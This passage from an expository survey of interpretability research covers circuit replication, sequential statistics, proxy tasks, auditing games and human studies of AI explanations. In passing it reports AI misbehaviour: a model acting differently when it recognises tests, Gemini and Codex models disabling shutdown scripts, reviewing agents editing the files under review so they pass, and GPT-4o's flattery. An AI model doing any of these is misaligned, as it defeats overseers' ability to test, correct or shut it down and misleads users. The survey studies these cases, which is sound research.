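Sequence completion is a counterexample to the strongest form of that doubt. Given a text in which B followed A earlier, and which now ends in A, a model predicts B. Rai and colleagues tested three models from different developers. In each model, a circuit found on any one of three variants of the task also worked on the other two. This counts as replication because the researchers tested the circuits on prompts they had not used to find them and got the same result in all three models. The claim is still modest, because three variants are few and the task is very simple.

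Another kind of success is reaching the same finding with a different method. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes name completion in GPT-2 small using sparse autoencoder features. The features that moved names corresponded to two of Wang and colleagues' name mover heads, and other features matched the S-inhibition, induction and previous token heads. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than repeating either one. However, the comparison focused on two sentences, and the researchers already knew which heads to expect.

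How much of a finding replicates can also depend on the level of description. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that one name mover head in GPT-2 small has the same role whichever name comes first, but receives completely different input signals in the two cases.

A finding can also be repeatable for an uninteresting reason. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) covers six tasks and five models, and finds that circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are highly consistent for most tasks. But ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own. Presumably the model needs many of the shared components for almost everything. A replication should therefore repeat the control experiments as well as the main one. By contrast, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*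 (2026) finds that, on average, 73% of the heads it identifies as representing a task were the same under two styles of prompting, while unrelated tasks often used different heads.

### Why checking early and hunting for failures distort the result

Researchers often watch the results as an experiment runs. Suppose someone wants to show that an explanation is right on at least 90% of interventions. They check the results after every 200 interventions and stop as soon as the 95% confidence interval is entirely above 90%.

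An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, but only if the researcher fixes the sample size in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the results as data comes in has more chances to mistake a lucky run for success. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19%.

Hunting for counterexamples causes a different problem, because it can distort the measured failure rate. Suppose 90% of the interventions of interest are easy, and the explanation fails on 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and it fails on half. The overall failure rate is 6.8%. If the researcher notices the failures and makes 37% of their tests hard ones, they will see a failure rate of about 20%. The tests are still informative, but their average no longer estimates the overall failure rate, and running more tests with the same mix would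 make the average more precise without correcting it.

### Intervals that remain valid

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) proposes a method that allows both practices. The researcher first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and a score that ranges from 0 to 1. The target is the average score over those inputs and interventions.

The method then replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, which has one interval for every possible sample size. With 95% probability, all of them contain the true value, so it is safe to stop at any point. The simplest version splits the allowed error δ (here 0.05) among the sample sizes *n*:

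δₙ = 6δ / (π²*n*²)

half-width = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2*n*)

The shares δₙ add up to δ. At 2,000 interventions the half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the same kind of interval when the sample size is fixed in advance.

A second version gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each candidate value *m* of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against it:

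money after *n* scores = (1 + λ₁(*Y*₁ − *m*)) × … × (1 + λₙ(*Y*ₙ − *m*))

Here *Y* is a score and λ is a stake that the gambler chooses before seeing the score. If *m* is the true average, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval therefore excludes every *m* against which the gambler has reached 20 units.

To allow for hunting, the researcher draws most interventions from the declared distribution and the rest wherever failures seem likely. They multiply each score by

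weight = (declared probability of the intervention) / (probability with which they drew it)

In the example, drawing 70% of tests from the declared distribution and 30% from the hard cases makes 37% of the tests hard, as mentioned above. Weighting each hard test by 0.27 and each easy one by 1.43 brings the average failure rate back to 6.8%.

Asiaee first applied the method to a network that reads handwritten digits, and to simplified versions of it. Each test swapped some internal values between two images and checked whether the full and simplified networks still agreed. The best simplified network kept 256 of 512 units. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, its estimated agreement with the full network was 99%. In that setting, the betting version of the method needed 64 tests to certify at least 90% agreement, while the simpler version needed 1,141. When the chance of a swap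 was 50%, agreement fell to 69%, so a certificate means little to a reader who doesn't know which interventions it covers.

The second experiment restored groups of heads in GPT-2 small during name completion. A group of 13 recovered 97.2% of the normal behaviour, and the betting version certified recovery of at least 95% after 357 tests. Just three heads recovered 96.4%, so this score hardly distinguishes a rough circuit from a fuller one. The score is also capped at 100%, so a circuit that overshoots the model, as Wang and colleagues' circuit did on the sentences with three Marys, would get a perfect score.

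To test the guarantee, Asiaee ran 500 evaluations with a check after every 10 samples. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of them. The comparison didn't include ordinary intervals, so it doesn't show how much worse the usual practice would have been. A sampler that learned from earlier failures needed more tests than plain random sampling. It took a median of 118 tests, compared with 88, to show that a poor explanation was below 70%, and 3,800, compared with 1,217, to certify a borderline one. The method benefits people who want to look for failures anyway and still report a valid average. Even then, as Asiaee says, a reliable estimate of a score doesn't show that the score measures the right thing.

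### Plans, public reviews and working code

Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from quietly changing their question, a problem that statistics can't do much to fix. Researchers publish their hypothesis, sample and analysis before they collect the data, as is common in medicine and psychology, so that readers can see any later change. In interpretability, this would suit a test of a finished claim, such as "this circuit will keep 80% of the effect on these new sentence patterns". It would be less useful for the search that produces the circuit. Cheating is also easier than in those fields, since anyone can run an experiment on a public model before registering it. A plan would be more credible if someone else withheld the test prompts from the researchers.

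Lan and colleagues want reviewing to continue after publication. They propose a public platform for replications, negative results, criticisms and partial results that are too small for a paper. Much of this material already exists, but it is scattered over forums, chat servers and private messages. Guidelines would develop from these discussions and stay open to revision, and an audit would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. Unlike a preregistered plan, continued reviewing could catch problems that nobody had thought of at publication. But it depends on volunteers to check other people's work. The paper offers arguments and precedents from other fields, but no trial of the platform.

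Bai and colleagues tried out their proposal to judge a paper by running its code. They used AI agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to review 30 projects. An AI research agent had produced 20 of these, and people had written the other 10. Half of the AI-produced projects replicated known results, and half addressed open questions. The reviewing agents ran each project's code and compared its plan, code, results and conclusions. Another agent, with no access to the report, repeated the experiment. Others tried to extend the findings to a new model, new data or a new method.

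Three of the researchers assessed the same projects with the same checklist. They found 87 failures, and the agents found 67 of these plus 51 more. Overall agreement was above 80%, but fell to about 45% when the agents could read only the report or could not run the code. In one project, the stated conclusion was that the evidence "strongly supports" a name-completion circuit, but the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. People took 2.2 hours per project on average, while the agents usually took under 30 minutes, but about an hour for the projects written by people.

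These numbers make the agents look somewhat better than the evidence warrants. Only one person assessed each project, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed. The agents also had three attempts, and a failure in any of them counted, which increases the number of extra problems. Over 90% of projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but the checks counted repetitive code and errors that the author had fixed a few lines later, so this is not the share of findings in the field that don't replicate.

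In early runs, the agents sometimes edited the files they were reviewing to make a project pass, although their instructions forbade it. They also missed 20 problems that people found, such as a result that was presented as covering a whole task but came from only one part of it. They seem most useful for the tedious work of checking that code runs and matches the text, while a person judges what the results mean. Outsiders can't use them on studies of commercial models whose weights are private.

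The agents' comparison of plan and code is a weaker check than preregistration because the checklist uses the final version of the plan, which the author may have changed after seeing results. For the projects written by people, the team took the plan from the finished paper.

### Whether standards would harm a young field

A common objection is that strict rules discourage exploration. Requiring 100 bootstrap runs and a registered plan would have delayed or prevented some of the field's early, informal work. Lan and colleagues accept that a new field benefits from being free-form, but think interpretability now has enough experience to begin setting standards. They ask only for minimal requirements, and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

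Another risk is choosing the wrong standard. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems in statistics, there is no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. Rai and colleagues found that edge overlap, a seemingly natural test of whether two prompts use the same circuit, was almost the same for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways (median 0.54) and pairs that transferred only one way (median 0.55). A journal that required high overlap could have rejected some of the best results.

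Sridhar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) have organised a workshop on these questions, *Interpretability as a Science*, for 11 December at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The workshop programme lists the contributors but does not yet provide the papers.

The objection is convincing for exploratory work that is labeled as such. It is much weaker when a paper claims to have found "the circuit" for a task, because other people will then build on that claim. Some of the checks also take little time, such as testing a circuit in a small model on a second sentence pattern. Researchers who can't do even that can name the one pattern they tested.

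## Testing whether an explanation is useful

A finding can replicate without being useful. Some researchers now think the best test of an explanation is whether it helps solve a practical problem, because people are less likely to fool themselves about that than about whether they have understood a network. Others worry that this test rewards shallow work.

### The pragmatic position

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) sets out the first view most fully. The team stopped making the complete reverse-engineering of networks its main goal, partly because progress had been disappointing. A project now starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help to make advanced AI safe. The team then picks a proxy task that it can measure on today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers more confident that they had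 moved towards the North Star.

Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model misbehaved 0% of the time on the company's existing tests, because it often recognised that it was being tested and chose the most ethical action. The rate rose to about 8% when a team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic edited the model's activations, subtracting a direction associated with being tested. This direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, but it worked at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which the field had spent years working on.

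This was clearly useful to the auditors, but the 8% is hard to interpret. If the direction also carried a concept related to misbehaviour, subtracting the direction could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda's team doubts that this happened but says researchers have to check. The team also reports that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without causing blackmail, one of the behaviours at issue. The measured rate therefore depends on the choice of direction, and a model that has stopped mentioning tests may still detect them.

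The team also changed its mind because of its own work on SAEs. For much of 2024 it measured progress by how well SAEs reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error would allow people to do. The team learned more from practical tasks. SAEs did poorly at making models forget information, but they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model knows facts about a person or place.

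The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down partway through a series of maths problems, the researchers read its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied, so they ended the investigation without looking at any activations.

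The new sentence solved the problem, but its success is weaker evidence about the cause, because a model with a mild tendency to resist shutdown might also comply with a more emphatic instruction. In follow-up work by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation doesn't cover every model that behaves this way.

A proxy task can also test understanding directly. Two researchers supervised by the team compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The models differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. When the base model was made to continue from "Wait", it corrected itself fairly well. The researchers guessed that reasoning training had mostly taught the model *when* to backtrack. To test this,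 they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The test could easily have failed, so the result supports their guess.

### The case for deeper understanding

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, replies that full understanding is still worth pursuing. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values. Each printout gives a little information, but the programmer's overall picture can still be wrong, whereas a proper debugger shows several false assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, which matters if future systems are very different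 from current ones.

Gao thinks that researchers doing ambitious work can measure their progress too. One way is to replace activations with ones predicted from a written explanation and check whether the model still performs well. Wang and colleagues' name-completion circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, it did this in new models that it had trained to be easier to interpret, so the comparison favours the newer work. Gao also says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but researchers can't compare two methods that both score zero, so they have to use weaker measures in the meantime.

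A commenter on Gao's post objected that full understanding is impossible. To answer any question about a model with certainty, someone would have to rule out any hidden structure that invalidates the answer, which requires knowing all of the model's detail. If the goal is only more reliable answers, the commenter added, it is no longer obvious how it differs from the pragmatic approach. Another commenter gave a better reason for distinguishing the two approaches. Developers who train a model against a warning signal also teach it to avoid setting off the signal, but someone who understands the cause of the problem might be able to correct the cause instead.

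Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the best-known case for deeper understanding in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants something like an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendency to deceive, desire for power or vulnerability to jailbreaks. He argues that testing a model's behaviour isn't enough, because a deceptive model would try to behave well. He would bet that such a scan will exist within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. He admits that knowing every concept and circuit in a model would not by itself reduce any risk, and that a gap remains between the theory and its practical value.

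Amodei shows why such a tool would be valuable, but not that research on circuits will produce it. He is optimistic mostly because of the pace of recent discoveries, but it is difficult to extrapolate from finding millions of features to detecting deception reliably.

### Whether the mechanistic programme is misguided

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the bet is a bad one. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following each molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can use might have to fit into a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they say, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller. Any short explanation will leave out the unusual cases, which are often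 the dangerous ones.

This is a strong argument against an explanation that is both complete and short. It is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, which doesn't have to account for the rest of the terabytes. But even then, the explanation may fail in unusual cases, as the three-step algorithm for completing names does when both names repeat.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers a similar argument without mentioning Hendrycks and Hiscott. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. But a deterministic system can still have no description short enough to use.

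Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that more than a decade of work has produced almost no useful results. In one of their examples, researchers spent months of intensive work finding a group of neurons in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but those neurons explained how the model did its task less well when the format changed slightly. In another, a neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers used a different dataset. They also include saliency maps among their examples, which is odd because Olah's programme began as an alternative to them.

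Potts gives counterexamples. The discovery of induction heads led to better versions of state space models, an alternative to transformers. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to build a leading image classifier. These are real benefits, but they made models more capable rather than safer. Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, a definition so broad that almost any advance in AI would depend on it.

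Potts largely concedes the point on safety, writing in August 2025 that he still had no success story to cite. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem.

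The audit of Sonnet 4.5 might be the best example in defence of the field. But Google DeepMind's team classes it as a use of model internals for control, not as interpretability, because the auditors didn't need to understand much about the mechanism. It also closely resembles representation engineering, the alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons and doesn't try to trace circuits. The audit therefore supports their alternative at least as well as it supports the research they criticise. Hendrycks and Hiscott have a stake in representation engineering, since they describe its successes as their own group's work, and it needs to be compared with simpler methods just as any other approach does.

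### When success on a proxy carries over

Nanda's team works on current models to prepare for future ones, so a good result on a proxy task has to be evidence about more than that task. Joshi and colleagues argue that a result provides such evidence only if it rules out explanations that would solve the proxy task but fail on the real goal. This is again the problem of identifiability, but here the choice of task is part of the evidence.

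As an example of a bad solution, Nanda's team describes a lie detector that works by detecting when a model writes "I should lie now" in its reasoning. If the proxy task used 100 lies, and the reasoning contained a written plan to lie for 95 of them, this detector could catch 95%. A detector that responds to something about lying itself could get the same score, but the first detector would catch none of the lies without a written plan. Testing both on 50 lies of that kind would distinguish them, while adding more examples with the original mix would not.

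*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, an imagined model that translates English sentences into Spanish, which requires a gender for "doctor". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the translation masculine could be responding to the profession, which would be a bias, or to a statement that the person is male, which would not be. Both explanations predict every output on the training data, but sentences about women who are doctors, or men who aren't, would show which is right.

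The proxy task is good enough if every explanation that passes it would also succeed on the real goal, even if several rival explanations pass. For example, two explanations of a lie detector might differ on which layer matters but lead to the same predictions about which lies it will catch. Someone who only wants to catch lies can ignore the difference.

Nanda's team would accept much of this. It warns researchers against optimising too hard for a proxy, and tells them to ask how the proxy could diverge from the goal and to test on other distributions. The difference is in how much reassurance these checks provide. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the assumptions under which a result will transfer, so that they know what to check and what failure to expect. This is reasonable for a present-day chatbot with a known range of uses. For a future system, nobody can list the rival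 explanations in advance, and the best available substitute is to test under many different kinds of change. Success on one model and one set of prompts is weak evidence about such a system, even if the score is high.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Even a result that transfers may not be due to the explanation, since a simpler method might have done as well. The clearest case is the SAE probe, which detects a property from the features that an SAE finds in a network's activations instead of from the activations themselves. Nanda's team expected a classifier built on a few understandable features to be more robust when the data changed, but it mostly wasn't. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that SAE probes fail when the data shifts. Joshi's team attributes this to training data that doesn't determine which features should generalise, and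 thinks researchers should improve SAEs instead of abandoning them.

SAE probes should generally perform about as well as probes trained directly on the activations. The SAE loses some information when it computes its features, and because it computes them from the activations, they can't contain anything about the input that the activations lack. An SAE probe can do better only if its features make the right rule easier to learn from limited data.

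| Task | Method under test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful intent in users' messages | SAEs | A simple baseline did better, according to AI Frontiers |
| Classifying text unlike the training data | Probe on a few SAE features | Mostly no more robust than expected of simpler probes, according to Google DeepMind |
| Detecting personal information | Classifier on SAE features | Seemed better overall but lost on English-only data, according to Google DeepMind |
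| Making Sonnet 4.5 less aware of tests | SAE features | Did not beat a direction from one pair of prompts, according to Google DeepMind |

These results are about SAEs. They don't show that looking inside a model is useless, since the simpler method in the last row also changes activations. Doing worse than simpler methods at detecting a known property also doesn't mean SAEs are bad at discovering unknown ones, and Nanda's team still finds them valuable for that.

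Steering also has to improve on prompting and further training, and Nanda's team says that better data or fine-tuning is often enough. Steering was well suited to the problem of a model's awareness that it is being tested, because realistic tests are hard to write. The model can recognise text written by another language model, which rules out most easy ways of producing such tests. However, Lee and colleagues cite evidence that the same steering intervention can work on one input and fail or do something unintended on another.

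Sometimes the task rules out the simpler method. In one project, every training example contained a misleading cue, and the researchers had to stop a model from learning it without changing the data. Several attempts failed before they succeeded by removing, during training, the parts of the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts. Anyone allowed to edit the data might have found an easier solution. The comparison is still fair if in some real cases nobody can remove the cue, as may happen when a capable model picks up hints that it is in training.

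### Auditing games

An auditing game tests whether people can find a problem in a model without being told what it is. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other groups investigate the model. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a game. The organisers know the objective, which they wouldn't with an ordinary model, so they can tell a correct explanation from one that is only plausible.

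Amodei describes an exercise of this kind at Anthropic, in which a "red team" gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. Several "blue teams" found the flaw, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can contribute to a successful investigation, but not how much they contributed, because teams without them might also have succeeded and the teams may have differed in skill.

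Google DeepMind's researchers admire the game that Marks and colleagues ran, but have doubts about it as a proxy. The investigators received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were the obviously suspicious ones used to create the model's hidden objective, so some solutions amounted to sophisticated text search. If a model acquired a hidden objective by accident, investigators couldn't count on finding such documents. Methods that don't look inside the model are also strong competitors to interpretability methods. Nanda's team reports that the best way to extract secret knowledge was to make the model begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue.

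A more informative game would randomly assign teams to work with or without interpretability tools, and would include models with no hidden objective, to measure how often teams report one that isn't there. It would also need enough teams to make a chance result unlikely. Suppose three of six teams have the tools, and only those three succeed. There are 20 ways to choose three teams from six, so if the tools made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that the three successful teams were the three with tools. With four teams, two of them with tools, the chance of the same pattern would be 1 in 6.

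### Locating a fact and editing it

Older research on editing facts also shows that a useful explanation may not be true. The study of factual recall pointed to MLPs in the early and middle layers, and ROME could change a fact by rewriting weights in that region. But in 2023, Hase and colleagues found that where a fact seemed to be located did not predict the best place to edit it, so a successful edit does not confirm that the fact was stored there.

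An edit can change a model's answer even at a layer that doesn't supply the fact. Suppose that after "The Colosseum is in", layer 5 adds 4 to the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris", and layer 20 adds nothing. Ablating layer 5 lowers the difference to 0 and ablating layer 20 has no effect, so the model gets the fact from layer 5. An engineer who wants the model to answer "Paris" could make layer 5 contribute −4, which would bring the difference to −4. Leaving layer 5 alone and making layer 20 contribute −8 would work just as well, because the difference would again be −4.

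A successful edit at a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stores the fact, unless the edit would probably have failed at a layer that doesn't. If edits at a layer succeed 90% of the time when the layer stores the fact and 85% of the time when it doesn't, a success multiplies the odds that the layer stores the fact by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. Likewise, if an edit at layer 5 works poorly, layer 5 could still be where the model normally gets the fact.

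The result dates from 2023 and concerns the methods of that time, so better ways of locating facts might still guide editing. Joshi and colleagues cite other work from that year in which edited facts reverted when someone reworded the question. An edit that only overrides a fact might well revert like this, because the model can still retrieve the original in other ways. Testing whether an edit survives rewording is therefore a better check on the explanation than testing whether it works once.

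An explanation's usefulness is better evidence that it is true when it predicts a success that rival explanations don't. The hybrid of the base and reasoning models is a fairly good example, since it would probably have failed if the base model couldn't backtrack properly. Subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5 provides weaker evidence, because misbehaviour would have risen whether the direction represented awareness of tests or something closer to misbehaviour itself.

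### A fair test

Suppose a team thinks it can explain how a chatbot recognises requests for malicious code, and expects the explanation to help detect them. The team should decide on the task before building anything, for example to catch as many malicious requests as possible while wrongly flagging at most 1% of ordinary ones. Someone outside the team should keep the final test prompts. Nanda's team allows researchers to choose a proxy task after exploring, which makes sense for finding ideas. But if researchers choose a task because the explanation does well on it, they need to test the explanation again on new prompts or another model.

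The strongest competing method that uses no interpretability might be a text classifier trained on the same labelled requests, or a language model with a carefully written prompt. The comparison should also include an ordinary linear probe, which uses the network's activations but no explanation of them, to measure how much the explanation adds beyond access to the network.

Each method should get the same labelled data, computing budget and working time, including time for adjustments. Otherwise, the favoured method may win by luck. If a team tries 20 equally good versions and each score has a random error of about 2 points, the highest-scoring one will look nearly 4 points better than it is.

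The test prompts should include kinds of request that were absent from training and that the detector would misclassify if a rival explanation were true. For instance, if the detector might be responding to the names of programming languages, the test needs malicious requests that mention none. As a null model, the team can repeat the whole procedure with randomly chosen features instead of the ones named in the explanation.

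The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Detector | Familiar malicious requests caught | New kinds caught |
|---|---|---|
| Built from the explanation | 92% | 81% |
| Text classifier | 93% | 70% |
| Ordinary linear probe | 92% | 79% |
| Built from random features | 88% | 72% |

On familiar requests, the explanation brings no advantage. On new ones, its detector beats the text classifier by 11 points but the linear probe by only 2. With 500 new requests for each detector, the 2-point gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The team could claim that the network's activations help to detect new kinds of malicious request and that its features do better than random ones, but not yet that the explanation improves on an ordinary probe.

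A method that loses such a comparison may still be worth pursuing. Potts recalls that people once dismissed neural networks as a dead end. But people could defend nearly any failed method this way, so researchers who continue should say what result would change their minds. Nanda's team gives itself about two weeks to explore an idea before looking for a practical test of it. Critics of the post replied that Newton and Darwin could not have named the uses of their theories in advance, and the team agrees that some researchers in the field should follow their curiosity.

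A task fixed in advance is also a poor test of whether interpretability helps people discover problems that nobody anticipated. To test that, two matched groups could examine the same model for the same number of hours, one with interpretability tools and one without. Each group's score would be the number of problems it reported that other people could reproduce by running the model.

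## Checking what an explanation does to the people who receive it

An explanation can match a network's computation and still not help the person who reads it. A doctor with a patient waiting can do very little with an accurate list of 26 attention heads. Yet even an explanation of a wrong answer can be useful. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. On some tasks where both they and the AI were wrong, people switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation of the AI's wrong one, presumably because it made them think again. Researchers therefore need experiments on people to learn whether an explanation helps, in addition to checking whether it is faithful to the network.

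### How the experiments work

The standard design gives the same cases to three groups. One group decides alone, another sees the AI's answer, and the third sees the answer with an explanation. Without the group that sees only the answer, the benefit of an accurate AI would look like a benefit of the explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) used this comparison and found that the AI's predictions made people more accurate, but that adding explanations had no significant effect.

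To see how the advice changes people's minds, researchers often ask for an answer before and after it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. One is how often people switch to the AI's answer. The other, for numerical answers, is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

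If someone values an apartment at $600,000, sees a model's estimate of $800,000 and settles on $700,000, the weight is 0.5. Neither measure shows whether changing the answer was a good idea. To judge that, researchers sort the cases by whether the person or the model was right, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does.

| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches |
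|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

If a person's first answer matches the advice, researchers can't tell from that case whether the person relies on the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls reliance appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Someone who accepts all the advice of an accurate system will get good results, but their reliance isn't appropriate by this definition.

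Trust is distinct from reliance. According to *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 texts, researchers usually measure reliance by observing what people do and trust by asking them, but there is little agreement on which questions to ask.

### Seeing inside a model that prices apartments

The best-known early experiments show how far these measures can diverge. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Some had no model to help them. The rest saw predictions from a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about the apartment. In each case, some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour between versions had to come from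 how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing the model's predictions, so in one sense they understood it. They also reported more confidence in their model than people who had the eight-fact model with its formula hidden. But they didn't follow their model's predictions any more closely, even though it was more accurate than they were.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to spot the problem, but they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't see it. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

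*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested explanations of an AI's individual answers. About 100 people in each group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone got 82% right, and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and stated confidence got 89%. Those who also saw the most influential words highlighted got 88%, which was not significantly different.

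The total combines two opposite effects. Highlighting the words that supported the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers then tried highlighting evidence for the other answer too whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with the AI on those reviews, but it didn't significantly raise their overall accuracy. Replacing the AI's highlights with ones a researcher had chosen by hand didn't significantly raise it either, which suggests that poor highlighting wasn't the main problem.

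### What the evidence adds up to now

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 27 articles on tasks where people choose between fixed options. Its effect sizes are standardised mean differences, meaning the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
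|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanation against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 11.5 percentage points, as in one recent experiment, then an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is about one extra correct answer in a hundred. The better studies found an even smaller effect. Haag also found no significant difference between explanations that score each input, explanations that show similar examples, and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the output. Results varied between studies, so some explanations may still be useful even though the average effect is near zero.

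Reviews of medical research seem more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. But most of these studies compared diagnoses before and after clinicians saw the AI's output, which means many of them may have measured the value of the AI's answer as well as the explanation. Counting positive studies also gives a small, weak study as much weight as a large, careful one.

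### More trust and better-placed trust

The experiment with the 11.5-point spread shows how explanations can raise accuracy without improving people's judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people assess used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations led people to follow more of the correct advice, 74.6% compared with 69.9% without them. People rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

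These figures imply that people made the right decision about 62% of the time without explanations and 65% with them. Someone who accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time. People improved by agreeing more often with a system that was usually right, and they showed no sign of getting better at spotting its mistakes.

Mishra and colleagues also compared people who saw only the AI's overall verdict with people who saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the car's specifications as well. Seeing the separate conclusions made people more likely to follow correct advice (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but less likely to reject wrong advice (35.8%, down from 41.9%). With an AI that is right 75% of the time, that is a net gain of about 2 percentage points. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right only half the time, it would be a net loss of about 0.6 points.

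The whole effect came from cars for which the two conclusions agreed; when they conflicted, seeing the conflict made no difference. When the conclusions agreed, people who saw the agreement rejected 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who didn't see it. People seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation from two independent experts, but both conclusions came from the same model, and the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its conclusions agreed.

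### When the explanation defends a wrong answer

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested how well such arguments preserve trust. Each of 205 people saw 40 questions from a standard knowledge test, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. After each question, people rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason.

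The researchers varied the type of reasoning, the kind of evidence, the tone, and whether the explanation used visual emphasis. For example, one explanation might cite statistics in a neutral tone, and another might flatter the reader. They also removed the explanations that seemed least trustworthy, as an attacker presumably would.

In about 65% of cases, people said they had based their rating mainly on the explanation. In these cases, the average rating was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, which was not a significant difference. When people relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all cases, wrong answers scored about 0.37 lower than right ones. The finding that trust was "nearly identical" therefore applies only when people judged by the explanation.

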